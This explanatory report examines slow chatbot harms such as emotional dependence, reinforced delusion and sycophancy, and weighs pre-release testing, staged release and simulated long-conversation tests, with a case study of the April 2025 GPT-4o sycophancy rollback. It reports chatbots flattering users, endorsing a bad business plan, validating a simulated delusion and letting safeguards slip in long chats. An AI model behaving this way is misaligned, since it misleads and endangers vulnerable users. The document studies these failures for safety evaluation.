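# Slow harms to chatbot users: what testing before release misses and what staged release can show

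## Harms that take weeks to appear, and the checks made before release

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The companies that build them test each new model for some days or weeks before releasing it, but many people then talk to it daily for months. A slow harm is a harm to a user that appears only after repeated use over weeks or months, so no one could find it in a first conversation or even a first week. The three that matter most here are emotional dependence, reinforced delusion, and harm through sycophancy. The cases used to illustrate them below are invented.

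Emotional dependence on a chatbot means feeling a need for it and distress when separated from it. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and disagree about whether it amounts to addiction. A woman who has just moved to a new city might spend her first week asking a chatbot about bus routes. By the third week, she is telling it about her day every evening. In the sixth, she turns down a colleague's invitation because she would rather stay in and type. In the ninth, an outage of a few hours leaves her in tears, yet a safety reviewer who read the whole transcript might find nothing to object to.

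A reinforced delusion is a false, firmly held belief that a chatbot's replies confirm or elaborate. The press calls severe cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. For example, a man sees the same number on several receipts and asks a chatbot whether that is odd. It replies that the pattern is interesting. In week two he pastes in longer lists, and the chatbot arranges them in a neat table. By week four he believes someone is sending him signals, and because the chatbot stores notes from earlier chats, its replies now mention "your signals" as an established fact. In week six he is sleeping three hours a night and no longer answers his brother's calls.

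Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. It becomes harmful when somebody acts on the agreement. Suppose a chatbot gives a café owner a series of answers that are each only a little too generous. He asks about opening a second branch, and it warmly praises the plan. Two weeks later he cuts the cash reserve out of the budget, and it praises that too. In week five his accountant objects, and he uses the chatbot to draft a reply explaining why she is too cautious. In week ten he signs a lease he cannot afford.

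Accounts of real users follow a similar pattern. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026), of a psychosis research department at King's College London, writes that clinicians and public reports describe a minority of users who drift toward delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks. He adds that people can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, even when the chat contains no overtly unsafe text. How far the chatbot causes such episodes is a separate clinical question.

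### What happens before release

The pre-launch window is the period between finishing a candidate model and releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, describes in detail what the company does in this period. Its automated tests are either single-turn or multi-turn. In single-turn tests, which cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model gets one message and produces one reply, and the score is the share of replies that do not help with the harm requested. For multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a second Claude model plays that user. The candidate passes only if it behaves appropriately through the whole conversation. The experts also read transcripts for patterns that are not visible in the scores.

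Developers also use red teaming, deliberate attempts to provoke failures, and often hire outside firms for it. One firm, 10a Labs, tested Fable 5.1 with over 6,700 prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. Red teaming of this kind assumes an attacker who wants something forbidden, unlike the woman in the new city. Finally, developers run small live trials. Staff use the model in their own work, and some developers run A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare measured results.

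Even within these tests, results for longer conversations are less reassuring. Anthropic reported that, without added instructions, its model gave harmless replies to 99.3% of risky single messages about suicide and self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of simulated conversations, plus or minus 14 points. The second figure rose to 94% with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer app. The two measures are not directly comparable, because the model has more chances to fail in a conversation than in a single reply. However, the expert readers saw the model sometimes relax a limit it had already set, and Anthropic lists holding a judgment through a long conversation as an area for improvement.

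### How long testers have had

The best-documented testing periods before release are those of outside testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) lists how long testers had access to models, using figures that developers and testers had published up to April 2026. miclchen searched for the figures with an AI model and spot-checked the results. The list omits models for which nobody disclosed a duration, so it may not represent the industry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, gives first-hand accounts for two later models, Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

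| Model | Date | Tester | Time with the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen, citing Anthropic |
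| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | 8 days | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks. All the testing windows in the table are shorter.

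Some claims about testing before release rest on press reports alone. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, relaying a Financial Times story of April 2025, reported that OpenAI gave testers days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* applied the claim to o3, but METR says it worked on that model for three weeks, so "days" cannot have held for every tester. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, also drew on the Financial Times in reporting that the UK AI Security Institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

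Almost none of the testing time in the table went on slow harms. METR used its ten days with Opus 5.5 to assess whether the model could speed up AI research. In its report on GPT-5, METR listed the effects of widespread societal use among the things it had not assessed. SecureBio looked at biology. Someone judging a developer's evidence should therefore ask how many days went on the harm in question, since these outside testers may well have spent none on dependence or delusion.

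Developers can start testing earlier, since training produces usable snapshots long before the final one. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release on 9 November. OpenAI has also said that it will let outside groups assess models during training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Starting earlier gives testers more time, but the model they test is not the one people will eventually use. This difference matters for a trait like sycophancy, which a late round of training can change.

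### Four reasons a harm gets through

Testing before release can miss a harm because the harm needs repeated exposure, because it is so rare that only a large group would contain a case, because it arises from the user and the model changing each other, or because nobody measured it. Only the first of these is strictly a matter of elapsed time, and a longer testing period alone would not reliably fix any of them.

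Dependence is the clearest case of harm from **repeated exposure**. The woman in the new city was fine in week one, as a million women like her would have been, so someone has to follow the same people for about as long as the harm takes to develop. Testers can simulate a user who gets through hundreds of messages in an afternoon. This is worth doing because, as OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), safeguards can weaken in long interactions. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. Multi-turn tests have tended to use five turns, according to Morrin, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. But even a long simulation can't show whether a real person starts spending evenings at home or lets friendships lapse.

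Delaying the use of a new model would not reveal slow harms such as dependence either. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compulsory testing period before a developer may use a new model internally, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, partly because some problems are hard to bring out in a short time. Ninety days would be long enough for dependence to form, but only if people used the model every day, and the proposal allows no use beyond safety testing.

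Adding people to a trial helps detect a rare harm far more than adding weeks does. If one user in 10,000 develops a reinforced delusion over two months, a two-month trial with 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of containing no case. Extending it to four months would barely help if most cases start early, but a two-month trial with 100,000 people would be expected to contain ten. Recruiting the people most at risk can sometimes reduce the number of people needed. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, found that signs of dependence were associated with very heavy use, while most of the users sampled talked to the chatbot in fairly neutral or practical ways. A trial of average users would therefore mostly recruit people at lower risk.

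Large automated tests are very good at catching a model's rare replies, but they can't show people's rare reactions to ordinary replies because the users are simulated. In August 2026, the research group Transluce published results from over 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. The conversations contained more than a million messages in total, or roughly twenty each.

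**Mutual change** can happen quickly and in a single user. OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. A model that explores the idea with friendly curiosity could subtly reinforce it. His next message is then bolder, and the model's next reply starts from that message. A test with a fixed script cannot show this, because the tester writes the user's messages before seeing the model's replies. The remedy is to let the user's messages change in response to the model, and to measure the person as well as the text. Morrin argues that nobody can reliably read a mental state from a transcript, and suggests asking people after each conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their belief, and how strong the urge to continue is, and then checking how they slept. Simulated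 users who react to what they read are a partial substitute, but only as good as the assumptions about how people react.

Sometimes a harm could have been measured before release, but nobody measured it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it noted that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, introduced new benchmarks, including one for emotional reliance, and gave baseline results for the 15 August version of the model. OpenAI had already claimed in August that GPT-5 gave more than 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, so it had some internal measure by then. The new benchmarks were offline tests of the model's replies, so if they had been ready in July, OpenAI could have run them then without needing extra weeks or users.

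This gap is closing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on emotional reliance for users under 18, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, includes a mental health benchmark and tests with simulated users. These tests still score how the model replies. OpenAI also warns that it built the Astra tests from deliberately hard cases, so the scores don't show how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. A measure also helps only if someone acts on it, as the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back for sycophancy, showed.

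Testing can miss a single harm for several of these reasons at once. The case of the man with the receipts is rare, his illness took six weeks to develop, and the chatbot's replies and his beliefs reinforced each other throughout. A longer trial with no other changes would probably still have missed a case like his.

### Staged release

If some harms appear only when large numbers of real people use a model for weeks, part of the evidence has to come from release itself. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to successively larger groups, usually its own staff, then invited testers, then a small share of ordinary users, then everyone. Between stages, someone decides whether to continue, wait or go back.

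Developers already release some models in stages. OpenAI first restricted GPT-6 Astra to limited internal use, then let its staff use it more widely. In September 2026 it released the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme, and said it would use the findings in releasing later models. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to a press report, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

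The reason in that last case was security, as it was for Mythos Preview, and stages designed for security are poorly suited to detecting slow harms. Engineers at a partner company are unlikely to be the users who give up social plans to talk to a chatbot. A stage that lasts a few days is also too short to reveal a harm that takes nine weeks to appear, however many users it includes. Staged release can add evidence about slow harms only if at least one stage lasts for weeks and includes ordinary users, some of them heavy users, and someone asks how those users are doing.

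Longer stages have drawbacks, including for users. Transluce found that newer models respond much better than older ones to people in obvious crisis. If a new model is better in this way, each week of delay keeps most people on the worse one.

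## The April 2025 GPT-4o update, check by check

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The update had done well in nearly every test before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, describes each kind of test and the decision that followed, which gives outsiders an unusually clear view of where the process failed.

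OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement. Staff spent the next two days monitoring early usage and feedback, much of which was negative. In examples that users posted and VentureBeat (2025) collected, the chatbot described a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. It also praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

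By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. To limit the damage quickly, it changed the system prompt late that night. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, so changing it did not alter the model's training. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said in a public question session that week that system prompts are too blunt to control something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. Users outside the A/B test therefore had the flattering version for about five days at most.

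### How ratings from users changed the model

After building a base model, OpenAI turns it into a chat model in two steps. It first trains the model on examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

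The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with changes to memory and the use of fresher data, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff examined it alone.

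A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose there are only two signals, a primary one, P, and user ratings, U, and that ratings have a share w of the total reward:

R = (1 − w)P + wU

The café owner asks about his second branch. A candid answer scores 0.8 on P and 0.4 on U, while a flattering one scores 0.5 on P and 0.9 on U. The candid answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62 when w is 0.3, but the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64 when w is 0.4. They tie when w is 0.375. Two changes that each raised w from 0.3 to 0.35 would therefore look harmless in separate tests, but would make the flattering answer win if OpenAI combined them.

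OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not give the real weights. It was less sure about the effect of ChatGPT's memory of a user, which it had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect.

### What each check measured

Offline evaluations run a model on stored questions, without live users. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, especially on behaviour. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. Yet the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

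Such a test was feasible at the time, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. OpenAI gave no safety scores for the update, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that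 the candidates that reached live testing scored among the highest on safety and intelligence. A model could do very well on all these checks and still flatter a café owner about his budget.

In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of real users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people preferred, and patterns of use. People liked the new version. Four employees told the New York Times reporters that it stood out among the candidates and that users were more likely to come back to it each day. OpenAI has since conceded that the test lacked the signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. Its account doesn't include how many people were in the test or how long it ran, so nobody outside the company can work out what a better measure might have detected.

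Only the expert testers had doubts. OpenAI asks experienced model designers to spend time talking to each candidate, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some said this model felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about a change in tone and style. The Times sources remember a more specific warning. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found the update off. According to the newspaper, the team objected that the model went too far to validate users and keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

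OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few expert testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users in the trial, and a week later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) treated this as the biggest mistake of all, criticising OpenAI for overruling the testers on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

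### What OpenAI has not confirmed

The two accounts give the same sequence of events but differ on how much OpenAI knew. OpenAI has confirmed that testers raised doubts and that it gave more weight to good results from users. Its account does not mention the Slack channel or say that daily return rates favoured the update. Those details come from unnamed employees. They matter because overriding a vague unease about tone is easier to excuse than overriding a warning about the fault that users found two days after release.

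Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, but they add little about the April 2025 decision. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General filed a complaint alleging that OpenAI designed sycophancy to draw users into longer conversations. The passage making this allegation relies on press reports and published research, not on internal records. Eight more states sued in October, arguing that OpenAI engineered the chatbot to be agreeable and then abused the trust this created, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, so the lawsuits are not eight independent investigations.

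Some claims in private lawsuits concern GPT-4o's first launch in May 2024 and are not evidence about the April 2025 update. According to Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026* (2025), plaintiffs' lawyers who filed seven cases in November 2025 said that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also alleges that safety testing before that launch was rushed.

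In June 2026 a group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on sycophancy and on user engagement and retention, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*, so internal records may still emerge. For now, the public evidence fits a less deliberate explanation than the one in the state lawsuits: OpenAI selected for user approval, which also made the model more flattering.

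### Why approval misled

OpenAI was using user approval as a proxy measure, something quick to record that stands in for a slower outcome, in this case whether the model was good for people. Thumbs-up ratings helped to train the update and then helped to show that it was an improvement. If a model has learned to win ratings through flattery, a test based on ratings will count the flattery as a success, so the A/B test could not reveal that the training design was wrong, only that training had worked as designed.

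The ratings also come too early. Users press the button seconds after reading a reply, long before they find out whether the advice was good. The café owner would have given every warm reply a thumbs-up weeks before he signed the lease.

Experiments have since shown that people prefer sycophantic advice even when it makes their judgement worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. On average the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in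 a park that had no bins. The top human answer was that people should take their rubbish home if there are no bins, whereas GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", as The Decoder reported.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments in which 2,405 people in the United States were randomly assigned to receive sycophantic or non-sycophantic replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much sycophantic replies changed these ratings, with the percentage change in brackets.

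| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The live chat had the smallest effects but was closest to ordinary use. The result has been public since October 2025, when an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported two experiments with 1,604 people.

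Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. OpenAI's A/B test used ratings, preferences and patterns of use to measure much the same things. A product team that saw only those results would have picked the sycophantic version, even though it made people less willing to apologise.

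Participants' judgements depended on whether the reply endorsed what they had done. Whether it sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference. A tester who listens for gushing language during the "vibe check" could therefore miss a model that endorses bad decisions in a sober tone.

These experiments provide little evidence about slow harms. Each participant had one short session, and the main outcomes were what participants said they intended to do. The "dependence" in the title refers largely to people's willingness to use the model again, which is much weaker than distress at being separated from it. The experiments also compared validation with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Two successive versions of a real chatbot would probably differ less than these two conditions did.

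### Would more time have helped?

Most of the evidence from April suggests that OpenAI didn't need to test for longer. Expert testers noticed something wrong before release, and the public noticed in about two days. A flaw that shows up this fast can be caught without a long trial, as long as someone is looking for it and there is a rule about what happens when they find it.

Running the same A/B test for another month might even have strengthened the case for launch by collecting more ratings from people who enjoyed the flattery. The extra month might have helped if the novelty had worn off, because early ratings can overstate later approval, but OpenAI would still have had to wait for a poor measure to become more accurate.

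A better measure could have produced results quickly. Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment had 800 participants, but judging by the spread of their answers, about 80 would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting the change it found in how strongly people felt they were in the right. Detecting the smaller change in willingness to repair the conflict would have taken about 480. A comparison of two versions of GPT-4o would need more people if the difference between them was smaller, but each person would still take part only once.

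The public spotted in two days what the A/B test had missed, probably in part because the test averaged everyone's reactions, while people shared particular replies. One absurd answer about a business plan barely moves an average rating, but thousands of people can read a screenshot of it and try the same question themselves. If so, the useful part of full release was that people read the transcripts and complained, which a developer can arrange with a much smaller group.

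Delaying the update until OpenAI had tests for sycophancy might well have prevented the launch. According to the New York Times investigation, the company was already working on such tests before the update and had to speed up the work afterwards. The extra weeks would have helped by giving staff time to build a measure, rather than by giving users longer with the model.

Relying on the public to catch the next case would also be a mistake. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, remarked that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was so bad at being a sycophant. A model that flattered users more skilfully would give them no obvious examples to share.

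The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the sycophantic ones, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, and it may have been better than its successor but still too agreeable. It had been in use for about a month without OpenAI having to roll it back. The newspaper reports that OpenAI did not want to go back any further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

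### What the rollback left unanswered

None of this shows what GPT-4o did to people who talked to it for months. The April update was in general use too briefly to produce a slow harm by itself, although it could have made an existing one worse. Some worrying signs also came before the update's release in late April, so it cannot have caused them. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a surge of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, confirmed on the record that these messages had alerted OpenAI to a new kind of behaviour.

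The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases are a strong reason to investigate, but without a comparison group they cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway or which version of the model contributed.

The rollback didn't allow a comparison either, because OpenAI moved everyone back to the older version at about the same time. OpenAI also mentions no survey of users' wellbeing before, during or after the update in its account. It could have compared the two versions by keeping a small random group of users on each, but knowingly leaving people with a model that validated delusions would have been hard to defend. The better opportunity came before the launch, when OpenAI could have asked the people in its A/B test how they were doing as well as whether they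 liked the replies.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two statements OpenAI promised, among other things, to:

- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally;
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good;
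- give more weight to expert testers in the final decision;
- sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback;
- give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback from users;
- announce even subtle updates, and publish their known limitations.

The second promise most directly addresses what went wrong in April, because better tests would not have helped if a good A/B result could still outweigh them. It is also the hardest to check from outside, because the public usually never learns about versions that a company decides not to release. The best evidence would be a dated record of a launch that OpenAI delayed or changed because testers objected, and the A/B results that it set aside.

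There is better evidence that OpenAI improved its tests and models. The Times reported that GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. OpenAI has also published results on emotional reliance since October 2025. There is much less public evidence on whether volunteers now try updates before launch, how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction, or how much weight it gives the result.

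The commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company looks at return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits often do show this, but people also came back to the version that OpenAI had to withdraw.

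## Simulating long use before release

A tester can produce a long conversation in minutes by having a second AI model play the user, as Anthropic does in its multi-turn tests. A third model, the judge, scores the chatbot's replies. Many conversations can run at the same time, so even a large test fits into a few days before launch.

To imitate the woman who has just moved to a new city, a tester might describe the user as lonely and afraid of rejection, and tell the model playing her to seek a closer bond with the chatbot. The model could start by asking about bus routes. If the chatbot replied warmly, the model's next message might be about her evening. If the chatbot suggested a running club, the model might answer that she would rather stay in and talk. The judge would score how much each of the chatbot's replies encouraged her to depend on it. A message and its reply make up one turn.

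### SIM-VAIL step by step

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, one of the largest tests of this kind. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which replies that would support most people strengthen the process that keeps a particular person unwell. An earlier version of the paper, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), gives the example of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who fears contamination. The chatbot's reassurance brings relief, so the person soon asks again and the compulsive checking continues, even though a reviewer might approve every reply.

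The researchers first wrote 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities with six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment (here, a strong fear of abandonment). The aims were to get the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance, become a close companion, play down symptoms or glorify an extreme state of mind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user and was told to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe reply. It could not ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so any harm had to come from how the chatbot handled a less obvious request.

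Each simulated user then talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing the user judged that it had drawn out a clear failure. The median length was eight turns. Judge models scored each turn and each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of mental health risk, including sycophancy and encouraging dependence.

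In 518 of the 810 conversations, the chatbot gave a reply that scored at least 7 for overall concern and came early enough for the researchers to study what followed, according to the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the study. Only two of these conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Replies to simulated users with the same six aims but no mental health problem were much less concerning. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok.

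Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, and therefore best, average score at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Claude models had also played the users and judged the replies, Weilnhammer and colleagues tested Sonnet again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still the lowest, but the change shows how much a result can depend on the models that run the test. The companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

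The replies became more concerning as conversations went on, with the steepest rise for mania and psychosis. The researchers found four typical patterns: concern stayed low, rose gradually, rose early and remained high, or rose and then fell. These patterns can't show that length alone weakened the chatbots' safeguards, because the simulated users were trying to provoke a failure throughout.

To find out what drove the escalation, the researchers replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies were less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, by about 0.7 points on the next reply and 0.4 points on the fifth. One safer reply therefore helped a little but did not reverse the escalation. Making the user's previous message calmer had a stronger effect on the chatbot's answer.

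The scores depend on the judge's accuracy. When 27 clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges, their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with each other's. The judge therefore predicted a clinician's rating about as well as another clinician did, but the clinicians often disagreed. They saw each exchange without the rest of the conversation, which probably made their task harder. They found the simulated users convincing and rated only 1% of exchanges as clearly artificial.

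These results do not measure the rate of harm among real users. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warned that SIM-VAIL deliberately provokes chatbots and so cannot show how often concerning conversations occur in ordinary use.

### Longer tests, and the product people use

Other tests run for more turns but cover fewer problems. Psychosis-bench, as Morrin describes it, uses 12-turn scenarios in which a delusion develops. A judge scores whether each reply grounds the user, goes along with the delusion or amplifies it, and whether the reply refuses or assists a harmful plan. The judge also counts how often the chatbot offers help, such as suggesting that the user contact a professional.

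*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) deals only with suicide risk. It recommends two conversations of up to 30 turns with each of 100 simulated users, ten of whom are not at risk and serve as a control group. The judge answers up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes or no, such as whether the chatbot neglected a particular step, rather than giving an overall impression. This made ratings more consistent. Chance-corrected agreement between clinicians was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between clinicians and the judge was at least as high. The narrow subject and precise questions probably both helped.

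Another weakness of most of these tests is that they send messages through an API, which lets software use a model directly, whereas most people use an app or website that may add filters and its own standing instructions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether this difference matters. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, signs of psychosis or mania, and home-made scientific theories. The model Kimi K2 played the user for 20 turns, talking to GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the ChatGPT website. Research assistants copied every message to and from the website by hand. They also graded each reply for four kinds of good behaviour, such as pushing back, and four kinds of bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion.

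OpenAI provided API versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 so that people could evaluate the models used in ChatGPT. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the ChatGPT website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did somewhat worse on the website than through the API. A tester who used only the API would therefore have overestimated how much OpenAI had improved ChatGPT between the two models. The models on the website did still improve, with GPT-4o showing three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5.

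Kirgis and colleagues also repeated a test through the same API two months later and got the opposite result. With only 14 conversations in each condition, the study's rates are imprecise, but evaluators still have good reason to ask when a test was run and whether it covered the finished product. Developers can automate tests of their own apps instead of copying messages by hand.

| Test | Turns | Subject | Tested through |
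|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | up to 10 | five vulnerabilities, six aims | API |
| psychosis-bench | 12 | delusions | not stated by Morrin |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 20 | delusions and conspiracy beliefs | API and website |
| VERA-MH | up to 30 | suicide risk | API |
| OpenAI's 2025 test | 40 | requests for instructions for suicide or self-harm | not stated by OpenAI |

### Whether safeguards weaken with length

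Morrin recounts that in 2023 Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. He also cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations in which models did worse over several turns than in single replies. One reason is that a model's earlier replies become part of the text it responds to next. Once it has told the man that his receipts form a pattern, it would have to contradict itself to call them a coincidence.

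OpenAI measured the decline directly in a 40-turn test in October 2025. It compared two versions of GPT-5 on conversations selected because they were especially likely to make a model fail. As the conversations grew longer, the August version gave fewer acceptable replies, while the October version stayed fairly stable. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. This suggests that training can remove much of the decline, at least for direct requests for dangerous instructions.

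A tester can also give the model an existing long conversation and ask only for the next reply. In its account of tests for GPT-5.1, OpenAI said it typically used very long conversations containing bad replies from older models. This quickly shows whether a new model will stop following a harmful pattern, but not whether it would have started the pattern itself.

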